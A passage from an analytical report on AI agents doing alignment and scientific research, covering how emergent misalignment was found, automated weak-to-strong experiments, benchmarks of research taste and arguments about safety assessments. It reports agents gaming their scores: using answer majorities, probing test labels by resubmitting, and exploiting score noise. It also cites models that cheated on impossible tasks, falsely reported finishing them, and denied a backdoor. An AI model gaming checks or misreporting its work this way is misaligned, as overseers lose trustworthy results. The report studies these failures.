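Such percentages depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose to compare. Suppose three models average 30%, 50% and 70%, and two scaffolds differ by 2 percentage points. The scaffold then accounts for about 0.4% of the variation among the six combinations. If the scaffolds differed by 20 points, it would account for 27% with the same models. A small share for scaffolds was close to inevitable in this study, because its two scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent writes its requests for tools, while its models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

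Other comparisons found large effects. Engländer and colleagues ran one fine-tuned model on the same software tasks in two scaffolds with nearly the same tools. The model solved 46.9% of the tasks in one and 25.2% in the other. The researchers' choice of tools and prompts also changed how often agents used a planted solution. In Choudhury and colleagues' guessing games, success rose from 39% to 71% when software, rather than the model, chose which of the model's questions to ask. *EvoSCM* (2026) keeps several competing causal explanations and revises them when evidence contradicts them. It gave more accurate explanations and predictions than ordinary agents in all three areas tested.

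So the claim that scaffolds barely matter is too strong. The study's narrower point still has some force, because the same reasoning faults persisted even when agents were given nearly all of a successful run to continue from. The study proposes that developers train reasoning itself, and that its tests could supply the reward. This might work, but an agent rewarded for writing that it has revised a belief may learn to write this without changing what it does. It would be safer to reward what the agent does next, such as no longer relying on a refuted hypothesis.

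### What better models have fixed

General progress in models has removed some weaknesses faster than any of these remedies. The best score on plots that contradict common knowledge rose from 9% to 73% in fifteen months, after the researchers' fixes had mostly failed. Exploration has also improved: in the text worlds of Ye and colleagues, GPT-4.1 discovered 49% of the listed items and Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 90%, without the special training. The researchers then gave each model's notes to the same small agent before it attempted its tasks. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the agent's success by 8.6 points, whereas the agent's own notes lowered it by 2.2 points.

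The remaining weaknesses seem to be subtler. No model scored above 16% on the less obvious data flaws that Posit (2026) tested in July, and in August agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol still rejected research ideas after tests too weak to justify rejecting them. Developers have the most to gain from working on problems like these, since a scaffold built to correct last year's errors in reading plots may already be unnecessary.

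Scaffolds can still be useful with better models. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol helped GPT-5.5 more than it did weaker models, and Posit's data-analysis assistant helped the larger Claude models but not the smallest. A model may need a certain level of skill to benefit from a demanding procedure.

It is also hard to tell how much of this progress is general. Companies rarely describe their training in detail, and it may already include rewards for exploring or for reporting problems. Ye's and Jiang's groups trained only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their methods clearly helped those models, but a model that already finds 90% of what there is to find has much less to gain from a reward for coverage.

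## Self-directed inquiry in automated alignment research

Researchers first noticed some failures of AI systems as odd results in experiments about something else. If agents take over much of alignment research, they will have to follow up results like these as well as fix the failures that people already know how to measure. Agents have done very well at fixing measured failures, but there is much less evidence about how well they follow up odd results.

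### How researchers found emergent misalignment

In 2024 Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, was studying whether language models can describe habits they picked up in training. A model trained to prefer risky bets, for example, called its own approach "bold", although its training data never used such words. Owain Evans, who founded the group, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the researchers wanted another example and chose insecure code. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole, without any warning about it.

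Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that when researchers asked the model to rate itself out of 100, it gave the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40. The low alignment score might have reflected only the bad code, but Jan Betley wondered whether the model was misaligned in some wider sense. At the suggestion of the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe, and it refused, as a well-behaved model would. They then tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored or which historical figures to invite to dinner. The model sometimes recommended taking expired medicine or suggested inviting leading Nazis.

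Evans at first suspected that the narrow training had broken the model, so that it gave random answers and some happened to be nasty. The group therefore trained comparison models. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) reports that a model trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance for teaching. The original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, while unmodified GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions, the insecure-code model's rate was about 6%. The group called the effect emergent misalignment.

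The researchers followed most of the steps of inquiry described at the start of this report. They noticed an anomaly, considered a mundane explanation and ran experiments to distinguish it from other explanations. They also continued after the napalm test came back negative. That test was nearly uninformative, because models trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests. The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, dropped ideas after similarly weak negative results.

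The rating of 40 was a success in the original project because it was more evidence that models can describe themselves. An agent rewarded for demonstrating self-knowledge would have recorded the number and moved on to the next model. The researchers had to set aside their original question to find emergent misalignment.

The researchers also found an anomaly they could not immediately explain. Models with a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour) tended to admit it when asked. But a model that wrote insecure code only when it saw its trigger tended to deny having one, and its answers changed when the researchers threatened a penalty for lying. Evans found this confusing at the time, but it makes more sense now that the group knows such models are often deceptive. An agent that drops whatever it can't immediately explain would therefore lose some useful clues.

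*Emergent Misalignment*, the slides for a conference talk by Betley, Tan and colleagues, calls the finding "a coincidental discovery". Zvi's *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans on a survey, run before publication, in which AI safety researchers judged a long list of possible results and rated the real ones highly surprising. This is only one success story, and nobody has counted the odd self-ratings that led nowhere. But it shows that every existing test can miss a serious failure until someone investigates a number that looks slightly wrong.

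Once people knew about the effect, they could measure it. Other groups soon produced it by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and OpenAI found that further training could reverse it. By then, studying the effect had become the kind of problem that agents are good at.

### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem in alignment that has a single score. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for this, a weak model labels training data for a stronger one, and the researcher looks for a training method that lets the strong model outdo its teacher. The score is the performance gap recovered:

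PGR = (strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model is 60% accurate, and the strong model reaches 80% when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the PGR is (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, or 800 hours in total. They could run any experiments they chose, read each other's findings on a forum and submit predictions for scoring without limit. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

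The agents directed most of this work themselves. In development runs, a fixed sequence of steps (propose, plan, write code, test) made them less effective. Without it, they ran small experiments to check an idea's main assumption before starting full training, which is roughly what the agents in the shadow evaluations failed to do well. People still helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Agents without one quickly converged on a few approaches and made much less progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans.

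The score of 0.97 overstates how generally useful the methods are. Because submissions were unlimited, the agents could tune their methods to the test set. The best method scored 0.94 on a new mathematics task and 0.47 on a new coding task. Another leading method worked on mathematics but reduced performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They tested only one idea this way and used a simple scoring method, so the failure may be weak evidence about the others.

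The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and used that instead of the weak model's labels.
- On code, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and which of those models tended to be correct. They also simply ran the code.
- Agents changed their prediction for a single test question, resubmitted, and learned the correct label from whether the score went up.

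To do any of this, an agent has to notice a regularity that nobody pointed out and change its plans because of it. These agents could evidently notice things, but they noticed and used whatever raised the score. When a regularity in the data spoiled the experiment, they exploited it, whereas a careful human researcher would have reported it as a flaw.

Anthropic suggests that running a large number of cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research judgment, and Wen and colleagues wonder whether agents need judgment or just diversity. Relying on volume or diversity is reasonable when researchers can use a reliable score to find the good idea among hundreds of bad ones. Without one, someone still has to judge which idea is good, and Anthropic accepts that evaluation could then become the main bottleneck.

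### Ten known failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to look for ways to train it out of a small open-weight model. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one processor.

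Every failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

Agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores 0, while one that closes 20% on all three scores 0.20. This metric makes it harder to score well by overfitting to one benchmark.

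The agents' scores rose on all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and selected methods kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, it raised that model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

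For a human comparison, 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and the study's team implemented their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans never saw a score, so they could not fix an idea that nearly worked. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the benchmarks without harming the model's general abilities, a fault that one round of feedback might have exposed. The agents also needed hours to overtake the best human idea, which suggests that they won by trying and scoring many ideas rather than by having better first ones.

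The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and noise shifts each score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be about 5 points too high. With four methods, about the number of human ideas per failure, it will be only 2 points too high. Results on the unseen benchmark show that the agents' methods have a real effect, but the study compares them there with an untrained model, not with the human ideas.

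In the next experiment, the researchers gave the agents in 30 runs one human idea each and told them to implement it faithfully, improve on it, and abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. Both sets of runs reached about the same scores. So for problems like these, an experienced researcher's opening idea seems to add nothing that the agents can't find for themselves.

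But people had already made the larger choices: which failures to study, which benchmarks represented them and which models to repair. Both kinds of run also began with the same survey of published methods, and for each failure the agents mostly converged on the approach that dominated that literature. On flattery, for instance, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, although different starting points had helped in April. The survey may already have served the same purpose as those starting points, or the newer model may have needed them less.

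Chen and colleagues' monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had simply retrained the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 was reported as the method for a failure. The researchers warn that their agents would have no score to improve if a failure were new or rare and had no benchmark. Emergent misalignment was such a failure until someone followed up the rating of 40.

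### When the score misses the point

Another team of alignment researchers has been giving tasks to groups of four to six Claude agents, which submit about 200 results to a leaderboard over about 16 hours. Three of the team's runs show how much depends on the score.

In one run, the agents had to install a backdoor in a model that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the score could no longer measure progress. They then built harder tests of their own and used these to develop a backdoor that did last. The researchers considered this the most successful of the three runs. When the researchers repeated it, the new agents also decided that the maximum score was too easy to reach and built stronger tests.

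In another run, agents wrote a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers have been absorbing their opinions from Claude, and a language model scored it. The agents soon worked out that the scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text to get a lucky one, so the post had hardly changed after about 150 submissions. Telling them to do good science instead had little effect, and a rerun with a different model ended the same way. One agent that restarted with an empty context began to collect real evidence, but it went back to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place.

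In the third run, on teaching a model new concepts, the score rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought the run was going well. The logs showed that one agent had decided the score was mostly noise and then submitted more than ten nearly identical entries to exploit the noise.

The evidence comes from only three tasks with one or two runs each, and the blog post task may have encouraged bad behaviour by fixing the conclusion in advance. Even so, it's striking that the best self-directed research came from agents that had nothing more to gain from their score. The blog post rerun also suggests that switching models doesn't guarantee an independent check.

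### Judging safety proposals

An agent with no score to optimize has to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgment on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

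Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and the other 18 models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Those 18 included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models available in August 2026.

With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's lead over guessing is doubtful. The lead could also come from picking the best of many, as with the 150 methods, because if 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would be expected to be about 60%. But Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and improved by as much when it scored proposals one at a time, which luck would not explain as easily.

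Fable 5 did considerably better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. The two figures imply that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Both proposals in those pairs answered the same question, and models tended to choose the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question improved models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, so part of the gap may come from a specific bias that developers could correct.

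The human figure is also uncertain. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, and afterwards they agreed clearly more often than chance only where they felt strongly confident. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the humans had discussed their judgments and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter calculated that the humans had spent about ten minutes on each proposal. As with the hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' survey, nobody carried out the proposals.

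No TASTE scores seem to be available for the models released since August, but two studies from October tested newer models on related skills. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight machine-learning problems, each with a fixed score and quick feedback, while a separate agent wrote all the code. The best human expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a comparable score, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.4.

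*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let six models choose what to test after reading a recent paper on language processing. An independent agent attempted all 415 proposed experiments, and other models judged 194 of them to be sound, valuable and new. But the experiment that a proposing agent ranked first was not clearly better than the one it had written down first. The judges were models, and the proposing agents had little reason to rank carefully because they knew that every proposal would be run. Still, together the two studies suggest that current models are good at proposing experiments and at learning from a score, while their ability to pick the best experiments in advance remains unproven.

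### How well-meaning agents could mislead

Bad judgment about safety research would be less worrying if somebody could be relied on to catch it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this may not happen. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and they assume that the agents are not scheming, meaning that they are not secretly pursuing a goal of their own. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

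1. An automated research programme has to produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of how likely it is that the next, more capable AI is not scheming. Developers rely on it when deciding whether to deploy that AI.
2. Making this estimate involves tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they must decide how much an indirect test tells them. They must also combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake.
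3. Agents that learn from flawed human judgments will make errors, and reviewers with the same flaws will miss them.
4. Agents' errors will probably be harder to spot than those of human researchers. Training for approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes no human would think to look for, produce more work than people can read, share blind spots with other copies of the same model, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.
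5. Most sciences correct their errors through further work and experience. If this assessment is wrong, developers may deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds out.
6. Honest agents could therefore produce a convincing assessment that leads to a catastrophe.

The problem of shared mistakes can be put in numbers. Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming. They have ten papers, each reporting a test that a harmless model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. The model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten tests rest on one assumption about how models work, that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and that any model would pass if it were. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and further tests of the same kind hardly reduce it:

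| | After 10 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are independent | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Tests share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false | 9.2% | 9.1% |

This can happen even if none of the ten papers contains an error. To find the problem, someone would have to question the assumption, perhaps because a small result didn't fit it. An agent that doesn't use such a result, as agents often didn't in the scientific tasks described earlier, removes the best chance of finding the problem.

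Anthropic's August study contains a mild example of results that are more telling together than separately. An automatic check rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and the chosen methods all passed. But scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check couldn't detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it passed each method, treating the drop as possible noise. If the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of ten falls would be about one in a thousand. The results were not fully independent, since they used the same questions and some shared a model, but the pattern is hard to dismiss. The researchers noticed it and reported it in an appendix, but the check could not detect it because it tested each method separately.

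Some of the premises are better supported than others. There is good evidence that agents make errors of this general kind. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. They admit that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their claim that agents' errors will be harder to catch than human errors is plausible, but they support it with reasoning rather than data comparing the two.

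The premise about iteration is strongest for an AI whose first serious failure would be a disaster. With weaker models, the usual process of correction works well enough. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment safely in a laboratory, and within months other groups had reproduced it and found ways to reverse it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their solutions on today's models, but doubt that the results will carry over to much more capable ones. Their argument therefore shows that honest agents could mislead us badly, but not how likely this is.

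### Using checkable research to automate the rest

More than a year before Bowkis and colleagues' paper, Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, had set out a more hopeful position, which they cite. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people tell whether it is good | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A score improves | Reducing deception on a benchmark |
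| "Normal science" | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Betley and colleagues' work |
| Conceptual research | Mostly by thinking about it | Philosophy, forecasts about the far future |

Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science. People have a good record of judging such work, even when no single score measures its quality, because they can keep correcting their judgments against experiments. So there is a real chance of automating it safely. Developers could then use a vast amount of automated experimental work to improve how they evaluate the conceptual part of alignment research.

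Agents could, for example, study how training carries over from easy problems to hard ones. If people can check physics problems at the two lowest levels of difficulty, they can train a model on the lowest level and test it on the next. The result gives some evidence about how well the training would carry over to a third level that they can't check. Agents could also test methods in which AI systems help people evaluate research, such as debates between models, and look for better ways to detect scheming. The goal at this stage is only for agents to match the best human researchers under human supervision, and supervising such agents is much easier than checking the work of a superintelligence.

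Carlsmith also finds some reassurance in commercial incentives. Companies want to automate biology and product design, which are hard to evaluate too, so they will put a lot of effort into solving the evaluation problem. But the solutions may come too late, and Carlsmith recognises that a flaw in a safety argument can do far more harm than a failed training run.

Bowkis and colleagues would object to the step from checkable to uncheckable work. They point out that success at predicting the results of existing honesty tests is only as informative as the tests. Without a way to evaluate the real task, nobody can confirm that the skill carried over. This objection is serious, but it applies less to a gradual approach in which each step goes only slightly beyond what people can check. It remains uncertain whether such steps reach far enough before the AI systems become dangerous.

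A more immediate difficulty is that Carlsmith's plan needs agents to succeed in the middle row of the table, because most of the work on better evaluation would take place there. Both Anthropic studies belong in the top row, where the agents' success is clear. The shadow evaluations and TASTE concern middle-row research, and agents did poorly at both. These results are a few months old and the samples are small, so better models may already have closed some of the gap.

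Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes and code from a finished project that is too recent to be in its training data, and measuring how well it continues the work. Researchers could adapt this test to study how agents respond to anomalies by handing over the project just after an odd result, such as the self-rating of 40, without marking it as important and with plenty of ordinary results around it. They could then count how often agents follow up the odd result and measure how much time they spend on the ordinary ones.
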